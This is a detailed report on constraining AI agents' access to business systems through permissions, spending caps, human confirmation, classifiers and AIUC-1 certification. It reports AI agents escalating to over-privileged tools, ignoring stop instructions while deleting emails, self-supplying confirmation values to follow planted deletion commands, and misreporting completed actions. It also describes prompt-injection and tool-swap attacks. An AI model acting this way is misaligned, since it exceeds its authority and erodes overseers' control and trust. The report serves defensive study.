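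The first call to any ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable. The agent had five turns in total and could try again, switch to another ordinary tool or use a powerful one. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small open models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were more likely to choose a powerful tool after a failure. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

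The test may exaggerate how often this happens at work, because the ordinary tools always failed at first and the powerful ones never did. But real services do fail, and an agent that reacts by overriding the rules is most dangerous during an outage, when staff are already busy.

Yang and colleagues instructed models in the prompt to prefer tools with minimal privileges, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same privilege level before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened after ordinary tools had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests, which does not teach them to use low-privilege tools for legitimate tasks, did not reliably help either. It cut one small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

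Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers showed three small Qwen models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and scores on tests of general ability barely changed. The training tasks differed from the test tasks, but in both, an ordinary tool failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that retrying works in this setup.

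Even after training, Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice in more than a quarter of scenarios. That is too often to rely on the model's judgment, so companies should, where possible, remove administrator tools that the agent does not need.

### What narrow permissions cost

The most visible drawback is that the system refuses some legitimate work. Risk-aware causal gating completed every task at its recommended setting, but at λ = 0.5 it failed half the tasks that needed a risky tool, and overall completion fell to 89%. The penalty was too small to outweigh the extra length of the authorized route, so the system chose the dangerous shortcut and then blocked it. A company would have to find the right setting for its own tools. The defense proposed in *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* kept 87.5% of useful work in its pilot.

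The delay these defenses add varies widely. With AgenTRIM, a job that used to take 20 seconds would take about 37. Betser and colleagues put two other defenses, CaMeL and AgentArmor, at roughly three to nine times the normal delay. Such delays may not matter for an overnight batch of invoices, but they would matter to a customer waiting in a chat.

Someone also has to write the rules that limit an agent's permissions. The system described in *Bounded Agents* (2026) needed a way of classifying actions, restrictions on combining them, and keywords for interpreting requests, all written separately for each of AgentDojo's four settings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), in a critique of Progent, calls writing policies by hand error-prone and notes that the security guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete.

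Language models can help write permissions, but not reliably. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the minimal permissions for a task, proprietary models reached 70–83% of the optimum and open models only 20–34%. The wording of a service's permissions can also mislead people. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scope for reading only events the user owns, but it gives access to fewer methods. Zhu and colleagues also found six real connectors that had more permissions than they needed.

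OpenAI warns that employees may turn to less supervised tools if controls obstruct legitimate work. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

### Many small actions, one large harm

Checks on single calls miss harm that builds up across many of them, a problem called the aggregation gap. Suppose a customer-service agent may issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. An attacker who gets it to issue 500 refunds of $90 takes $45,000 without exceeding the limit. An agent that may look up one customer at a time can also copy the whole customer list through repeated lookups. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulation as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

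The run-time systems above mostly leave this gap open. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk labels do not capture tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in a sequence. MiniScope does not guarantee protection against extra calls within a scope the user has already granted. Noyan's prohibited combinations catch pairs of tools that someone has thought to forbid, but they do not catch an agent that uses a single permitted tool 500 times.

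Capping the running total of payments can prevent much of the loss that checking each payment separately would miss. The daily cap in the invoice example works this way, with the payment system adding up the payments. The total has to cover all the agents that can cause the same harm. If ten agents each have a $5,000 daily limit and an attacker can reach all of them, the combined limit is $50,000 a day. It is safer to keep the count in the payment system than in each agent, because all the payments pass through that system.

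A harmful action may also be split across agents with different permissions, so that no one agent's total permissions reveal it. Parisel's method for finding indirect links between agents can help by examining permissions before deployment and identifying combinations that warrant run-time checks, approval or a redesign. It does not monitor what the agents do after deployment.

Limits on data access are harder to set than limits on spending. A limit of 200 customer records a day would slow an agent copying the customer list, but an attacker could spread the copying over several weeks, and a busy support team might need 300 records on an ordinary day. The number of records is also a poor measure of their value, since one file of unannounced merger terms could matter more than thousands of delivery addresses.

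## Requiring a person to confirm consequential actions

Limits on amounts and records do not stop a harmful action that stays within them, such as the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example. Requiring confirmation gives a person a chance to notice such an action. How often they notice depends on how the company writes the confirmation rule and how many confirmation requests it sends them.

### Writing the rule

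The company has to choose which actions require a person's confirmation. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Taken literally, that covers most of an invoice agent's work, so many designs sort actions by risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers. The agent can look things up without asking. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. Risky, irreversible or expensive actions wait until the user approves, rejects or changes them. The notification tier works only if somebody is watching, so it offers little protection when an agent processes invoices overnight.

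Some actions may be too dangerous for any of these tiers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is willing to bear, detecting it afterwards is not enough. The agent should either lack permission for the action or pass it to a separate process that contains no agent and has its own authorization. For example, an invoice agent could report that a supplier has sent new bank details and leave an employee to phone the supplier and enter the details.

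Software should assign the tier according to what the action does. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, the software converts each proposed action to a standard type before scoring its risk, so the model can't lower the score by describing the action differently. Similarly, a contract renewal should face the same rule even if an invoice agent calls it a "routine payment".

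The company also has to decide who confirms each action. The clerk who gave the agent the task knows what they asked for and is usually nearby. But the clerk may have no authority to sign a contract, and may believe the same forged invoice that misled the agent. A finance manager who had no part in the task is a more independent check, but knows less about it and may take longer to answer. *AuthGuard-R* requires more approvers as the risk rises, and for the most dangerous actions it requires a set number from a group, such as two of three supervisors.

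The person confirming an action can judge only what the prompt shows. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A prompt such as "Pay $1,850 to a paper supplier, into an account it has not used before" gives a manager details to check, whereas "Allow the payment tool to run?" does not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

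Where possible, these details should come from the system that will carry out the action, because the agent's account may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

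### What a yes covers

If a user can answer "always allow", one approval may cover thousands of later actions, and the tool may change after the user approves it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced an attack that relies on such a change. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software tied the approval to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it tied the approval to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description and checked that fingerprint at every call.

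*Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the evidence the person reviewed, the version of the policy in force and the path the workflow takes. The software enforces the approval at the point where the irreversible action happens. If a manager approves a payment and the agent then substitutes another bank account, the approval should no longer be valid.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may simply be tired. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from a user's habits when to stop asking for confirmation, but such software may be learning from approvals the user gave without thinking.

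A user's refusal can also be ambiguous. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, the simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to email a file to an outsider might try uploading it to a public site.

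The rule must also cover what happens when nobody answers. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 168 tools on MCP servers that by default ask the user before a destructive action, such as deleting data or moving money. The application running the agent has to relay the question, and some applications can't. In that case, 130 of the tools could still run without a person's answer, because 30 went ahead without confirmation and 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could supply. The other 38 refused to run.

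Refusing a payment that nobody has confirmed is usually the better default, since a late payment tends to cost less than a stolen one. The company then needs a deputy who can approve payments when the manager is on holiday, or unpaid invoices will pile up.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

The easiest way to set up confirmation is to tell the agent to ask first, but the agent may ignore that instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A company also cannot count on a model to ask on its own initiative. In one *AgentAbstain* case, the instructions moved from internal analysis to mass public distribution, and Gemini 3 Flash sent the broadcast without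 checking.

Some tools refuse to run unless the call includes a value such as "confirm=true". The model writes the call, so it can add the value itself without a person's approval. Yao and colleagues tested this by asking agents to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. In the runs where the planted text did not mention the confirmation value, the models attempted the extra deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times by supplying the value themselves. All five models were low-cost, and one never attempted the extra deletion. Stronger models might attempt it less often, but they could supply the confirmation value just as easily.

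Real confirmation therefore requires software outside the model's control that pauses the call and accepts an answer only from a person. Yao and colleagues found that MCP servers and agent applications often rely on each other to provide this check. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82–95%). Of 41 open-source applications and software kits for building agents, 32 had no approval step by default.

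The researchers then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in that group. In 60.7% of the pairs, nothing required a person's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%. These figures reflect default settings, and 12 of the 16 software kits offer a way to add approval. A company should therefore check that its agent stops and waits for approval, for example by asking it to delete a test record.

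Requiring both the application and the server to ask for confirmation creates a different problem, because the server can't detect whether the user has already approved the action in the application. If every destructive tool required its own confirmation, 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal, sometimes after the user had already given that approval.

### Calculating what gets through

A confirmation rule stops a harmful action only if it sends the action to a person and the person recognizes the harm. Let r be the share of harmful actions that the rule sends to a person, and c the share of those that the person catches. The rule stops r × c of the harmful actions, so the share that still goes through is

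1 − rc.

If the rule sends 90% of harmful actions to a reviewer (r = 0.9) and the reviewer catches 70% of those (c = 0.7), then 1 − 0.63 = 37% of harmful actions still go through. Even a perfect reviewer would miss 10%, because the rule never sends those actions for review. Like attack success rates, the formula ignores severity, so failing to stop a $50 payment counts as much as failing to stop a five-year contract.

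Reviewing also takes time. At three minutes each, confirming all 2,000 of the invoice agent's monthly payments would take 100 hours, while confirming 300 would take 15. The company can save 85 hours a month if it can pick out the 300 payments most likely to be harmful, such as those to a new bank account, above the purchase order amount or involving a new commitment.

Requiring confirmation for all 2,000 invoices instead of 300 raises r to 1, but it may lower c, because the reviewer has almost seven times as many requests and nearly all of them are harmless. In this example, it would stop more harm only if the reviewer still caught more than 63% of the harmful invoices.

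A high approval rate is hard to interpret. Suppose four of the 2,000 invoices are fraudulent and all four are among the 300. A perfect reviewer would approve 296 of the 300, or 98.7%, while a careless one might approve them all. To measure c, the company has to test its reviewers with requests it knows to be bad.

### How people answer confirmation prompts

Researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need to step in. Later studies found that people monitor reliable machines less closely. They also described automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence.

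Salerno and colleagues cite older research on security prompts in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. Other studies found that people notice a warning less after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation. Those prompts mostly concerned a known resource, such as a phone's camera. An agent may ask the user to approve a command it has just composed, and the user then has to judge both what the command does and whether it fits the task.

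Most of the recent figures come from coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

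Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than requests to run routine commands, or they may have more opinions about how to do a job than about whether to run a command.

Because approval rates don't show how many dangerous actions people approve, Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each tester's coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so employees protecting their own systems might do better. A further caveat is that Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual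 approval with an automated check.

Reviewers were more careful in Yan's study, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let about 40% of those seven through. They saw only 18 prompts, so they had less time to grow tired than a programmer who answers dozens a day.

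Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would have helped little. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect, against 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Checking code is harder than checking most invoices, but the estimate of three minutes per confirmation may still be too low. At ten minutes each, the 300 confirmations would take 50 hours.

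The table shows the formula's results for these catch rates. The studies tested different people on different tasks, so the results give a rough range, and averaging them would make no sense.

| Reviewers | Share caught (c) | Share of harmful actions still going through if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the invoice example | 70% | 37% |
| Yan: people approving each action in a simulated day | About 60% | About 46% |
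| Dissanayake and colleagues: people checking code with a hidden defect | 39% | 65% |
| Anthropic: testers shown one dangerous command | 13.6% | 88% |

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from ordinary work. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve some of the extra trust. But because comments dropped, they suspect that reviewers were also looking less closely.

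### The dispute over human review

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the objection that companies will soon run thousands of agents. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people cannot audit reasoning at machine speed and merely act as a rubber stamp, which creates a false sense of security. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* treats Anthropic's 93% figure as an admission that human review does not work as a safety control.

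Whether human confirmation can scale depends more on how often each agent asks than on how many agents there are. If 1,000 agents each ask for one confirmation an hour, they make 8,000 requests in an eight-hour day. At three minutes each, these requests take 400 hours, or a day's work for 50 people. If each agent asks only once a day, the requests take 50 hours, or a day's work for about six people.

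Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that securing agents requires human authorization that others can verify. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the Black Hat conference called for human oversight alongside separate identities and task-specific permissions for agents. The argument for confirmation is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, because a later review would come too late to prevent them.

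People disagree about human confirmation partly because they are discussing different actions. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, who calls human review "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". That remark concerns defending a network, where a breach can take thirty seconds and a defender can usually reopen a connection blocked by mistake. A supplier's invoice can normally wait an hour for a person to approve it.

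In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks argues that people should review outcomes, and whether the agent stayed within its limits, instead of approving every action. In his example, an agent repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. and a person reads a summary in the morning. He contrasts this with a badly built agent that also makes three other changes, which the person reading the logs never learns about. Reviewing outcomes therefore depends on complete records. It also suits reversible repairs better than payments, where it can only limit how long the losses continue.

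Confirmation can also keep agents from completing useful work. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the model GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 40% of sessions with no defense (94 of 234), but in only 26% of sessions with confirmation by a simulated user (7 of 27). Confirmation was still among the defenses that allowed the least harm, although the researchers did not test it against attacks designed to bypass it.

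The evidence supports requiring confirmation only for actions that are irreversible and rare enough for a reviewer to examine properly. A company should set its other limits on the agent on the assumption that the reviewer will sometimes approve an action they should have rejected.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Yan's study suggests that prompting people less often is not enough to solve the problem of fatigue. One group of participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group asked to approve every action.

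The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why this group approved more. For a company, the results suggest using "never" wherever it already knows the answer is no. If an invoice agent should never sign a contract, the company has no reason to ask a manager each time.

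*Trident* (2026) instead tries to keep the attacker's action from ever reaching the user. Under attack in a test called ReplanInject, it asked for approval about once per run. The agent proposed the attacker's action in only 6.7% of runs, so the user's judgment mattered to the attack only in those. But fewer than one request in ten showed the attacker's action, and a user who is used to harmless requests may miss a harmful one. Allowing at most one approval also lowered the share of attacked tasks completed to 48–59%, depending on the model, from 54–74% with no limit.

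Better confirmation prompts have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside, so nobody has to approve each step. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes suit an agent that writes and tests code, but they can't contain a payment, which has to take effect outside. An invoice agent can still match invoices and prepare a batch of payments in a sandbox, so that a person has to confirm only the finished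 batch. That reduces the number of confirmations, but each one covers more money and takes longer to check.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

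In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The classifier did worse on a harder test in March. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, while blocking 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. An invoice agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "keep the invoice work running" as permission to renew a contract.

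Automated review did not always do better than people. In Yan's study, it let through about 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% when a person had to approve each action. The two studies used different reviewers and different actions, so a company would have to test a reviewer on its own agent's work before relying on it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, but returns to manual confirmation when the work affects other teams. OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a review model, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. A sensible division is to let the automated reviewer approve routine actions and pass doubtful ones to a person, but to send irreversible actions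 above a set size to a person regardless of the reviewer's result.

Suppose a second person must also approve each action, each of the two catches 70% of the harmful requests they see, and their mistakes are independent. Both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of those harmful requests, so together they catch 91%. With r = 0.9, the share of harmful actions that goes through falls from 37% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.91, or about 18%. The time spent on 300 confirmations doubles to 30 hours.

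It is optimistic to assume that two people approving the same action will make mistakes independently. If both see the same misleading prompt, both may believe it, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. It helps if the second person works from different evidence. For example, one manager could compare the invoice with the purchase order while another confirms the bank account with the supplier by phone.

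Companies can also try to keep reviewers alert. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating them and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals, though they did not test either idea. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A company could therefore add fake bad requests to the queue, which would also let it measure c. However, the second group had only six people, and if the effect does fade after a single good result, the fakes would have to be very frequent.

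## Asking the supplier for certification or an audit

A company can set and test its own permissions and confirmations, but it usually can't see what happens at the supplier, such as how the supplier stores customers' credentials, who can change the agent's instructions, or whether anyone has tried to trick the agent into misusing its tools. Few suppliers would let every customer send in auditors, so a supplier usually pays one assessor and shows the result to all its customers.

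### What the main documents cover

A SOC 2 report covers the controls a company runs over its services. Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that licensed independent accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess controls over an organization's information systems. The criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A Type I report assesses how the controls are designed on one date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months, so it is stronger evidence.

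A SOC 2 report might show the buyer of an invoice agent that the supplier promptly removes former employees' access, but it won't show how the agent reacts to a planted instruction. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks specific to agents fall outside SOC 2's scope. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, and comments on the draft are due by January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

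ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company governs its AI. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, by Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, gives a sample scope statement for an imaginary company whose product is called the Debra AI Agent. A hurried buyer could read a certificate with that scope as certifying that Debra is safe, but it would certify only the management system around Debra. A company with a proper review process can still give its agent too much access.

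AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers the agent itself. It combines an audit of the supplier's controls with technical tests of a named agent.

| Document | What it covers | Who stands behind it | What it leaves open for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The supplier's controls over its services | A licensed accounting firm, using the AICPA's criteria | Whether planted text can make the agent pay the wrong account |
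| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the supplier governs its AI | A certification body, itself accredited | How the agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent's controls and its behavior in tests | AIUC, after an audit by a firm that AIUC has accredited | Whether the buyer has set the agent up safely |

A supplier may hold all three. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to AIUC's consortium of security leaders, welcomes AIUC-1 as a way to add controls for agents to what companies already have. The AICPA has partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

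NIST has no equivalent certificate. Its AI Risk Management Framework is guidance, and Zeltser notes that it offers no direct path to certification. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is a program for developing standards, so a supplier can contribute to it but can't show a buyer a certificate from it.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The full text of the July 2026 release appears in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release lists 53 requirements but marks two as retired, leaving 51. They fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

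Each requirement has controls, the specific measures that meet it, which the release labels "should" or "may". The release gives no total, but the live requirements have about 180 controls if each measure is counted separately, and roughly 120 of those are "shoulds". The figure of 130 reported in mid-2026 may come from grouping related measures, as AIUC does when it numbers the evidence an auditor collects.

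Four requirements bear most directly on access to business systems:

- A003 limits an agent's access to data "based on task, user role, agent role and context".
- B006 calls for safeguards against agents "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges".
- D003 covers tool calls. Its "shoulds" include restricting the agent to approved functions and MCP servers, checking the values in each call, logging calls, and "rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use".
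- D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months.

These are close to the limits on tools, arguments and running totals that a careful company would set for itself. But some of the finer limits are optional under A003, such as granting permissions only for a specific subtask and preventing a sub-agent from silently inheriting its parent's elevated permissions.

Human confirmation is also optional. D003 lists "requiring human approval for sensitive tool operations" as a "may", which AIUC describes as a supplemental control that a supplier can select. Two other requirements are optional in full, C007 on flagging high-risk outputs for human review and C009 on letting users pause or stop the system. An agent could hold a valid certificate and pay suppliers without anyone confirming the payments. Omitting confirmation may be defensible for small payments, given how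 often reviewers approve harmful actions, but a buyer who assumes that certification includes it could be wrong.

The requirements cover safeguards, tests, and records of what the supplier fixed, but none sets a maximum failure rate. Two certified agents could therefore differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed, and a buyer can compare them only by asking for the test results.

### From scoping to retesting

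Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a customer-service agent, divides the process into four steps that take 4–10 weeks in total.

The process starts with scoping, when the supplier defines the product to be certified and sets up a test environment. The certificate's value depends largely on this step. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and has discretion over the tools, data flows and deployment context. A supplier could certify a low-risk agent that reads documents and leave out the one that makes payments.

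The supplier then collects evidence, including its policies, contracts and proof that the technical controls exist. Sensiba, which audits against AIUC-1, reports that an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. These are harder to fake than a written policy because the auditor can check the logs to see whether a spending cap ever blocked a payment.

AIUC runs the technical tests, which look for problems such as false statements, unsafe tool calls and vulnerability to planted instructions. Before it receives the certificate, the supplier fixes the problems found. The auditing firm Schellman writes in an account for the Cloud Security Alliance that AIUC helps with those fixes. The certificate therefore describes the repaired agent, and a buyer who wants to know how many attacks worked at first has to ask for the earlier results.

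The auditor combines the evidence into a final report. Sensiba says this report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months and another audit at the end.

The scheme is still young, and certified suppliers tend to announce that they are the first of their kind. In May, Fieldguide (2026) called itself the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work. In August, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first Big Four accounting firm to be certified. In November, BlackLine became the first certified "agentic financial operations platform", according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

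Schellman was the first auditor to join. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. The Cloud Security Alliance plans to mark certified companies in its public STAR registry, which would give buyers a better check than a badge on the supplier's website.

### How to read a certificate

A buyer should ask for the audit report behind the certificate and compare it with the agent it is about to deploy.

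The first thing to compare is scope. KPMG's certificate covers a platform called aIQ Capture, so it isn't evidence about any other agent KPMG might offer. Fieldguide warns that a supplier can hold a certificate for a general-purpose chatbot while the agent doing the customer's work is untested. The report should identify the agent, the model version, the tools and the data flows. According to Zeltser, a report that refers only to "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer's organization uses.

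The date of the last test matters more than the date on the certificate. Zeltser recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An eleven-month-old certificate with a retest from last week may be better evidence than a four-month-old certificate whose supplier can't produce a retest.

The buyer next checks the exceptions, which in a SOC 2 report are the cases where the auditor found that a control had not worked. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. For AIUC-1, the buyer needs to know which weaknesses remain, which optional controls the supplier left out, and which requirements the auditor considered inapplicable. Zeltser also suggests looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, which documentation alone can sometimes satisfy.

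Finally, the buyer should ask what has changed since the last test. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, different instructions, added tools, wider permissions and higher transaction limits. Its requirement E004 makes these changes easier to find because the supplier must document which changes need approval, who approves them and the evidence behind each approval. A buyer can ask for every approval recorded since the last test.

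The number of tests is less informative than it looks. KPMG reported more than 900 for aIQ Capture. Suppose an invoice agent passed 900 tests without a failure, and the tests were a random sample of the situations it would meet at work. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, at about

3 / 900 = 0.33%.

At 2,000 invoices a month, that still allows almost seven failures a month. If only 100 of the tests involved payments, the limit for payments would be 3%, or 60 invoices a month. The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for the situations in which the agent fails.

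### A valid certificate that doesn't cover the request

Suppose a supplier's invoice agent received its certificate on June 1, 2026, and passed a retest on September 1. On October 20, the supplier added a tool that sends payments and another that edits suppliers' bank details. On November 5, a buyer considers letting the agent pay invoices of up to $10,000.

| | What the audit and retest covered | What the buyer is asked to allow |
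|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reading invoices and purchase orders, preparing draft payments | The same, plus sending payments and editing bank details |
| Latest test | September 1 | No test since the new tools arrived on October 20 |
| Worst outcome | A bad draft or a leaked record | Money sent to a thief, or a changed account number that misdirects later payments |
| Human confirmation | Not selected, since the agent only drafted payments | None for payments up to $10,000 |

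The certificate is genuine and valid until the end of May 2027. The supplier has also kept to the testing schedule, since the next retest isn't due until December 1. But nobody has tested whether a planted instruction can make this agent pay the wrong account.

The buyer can give the agent the access the audit covered and have a clerk send the payments. It can also ask the supplier to bring the retest forward and include the new tools. The supplier shouldn't need to repeat the whole audit, because AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment when the supplier can show which parts a change didn't affect.

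AIUC would want evidence for a similar agent that might issue an unauthorized refund, including the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits, records of its calls, and a test in which an assessor tries to make it act outside its authority. The report should also record what the assessor counted as a pass, what went wrong, how the supplier fixed it, and what risk remains. The buyer then decides whether that risk is acceptable.

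A successful retest would not cover the buyer's own setup. The supplier's test environment might have a $500 payment limit, while the buyer's payment system has none. AIUC itself wants the Financial Stability Board to state that supplier-level certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Before letting the agent make payments, the buyer should try a few forbidden ones in its own test environment, such as one above the limit and one to an unapproved account.

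### Who pays for the assurance

The supplier chooses and pays the auditor under AIUC-1, as it does for SOC 2. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and that the same pressure could affect how closely an AIUC-1 auditor examines the evidence.

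AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. If it becomes stricter, it may certify fewer agents and have fewer insurance customers. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies. Companies pay these agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

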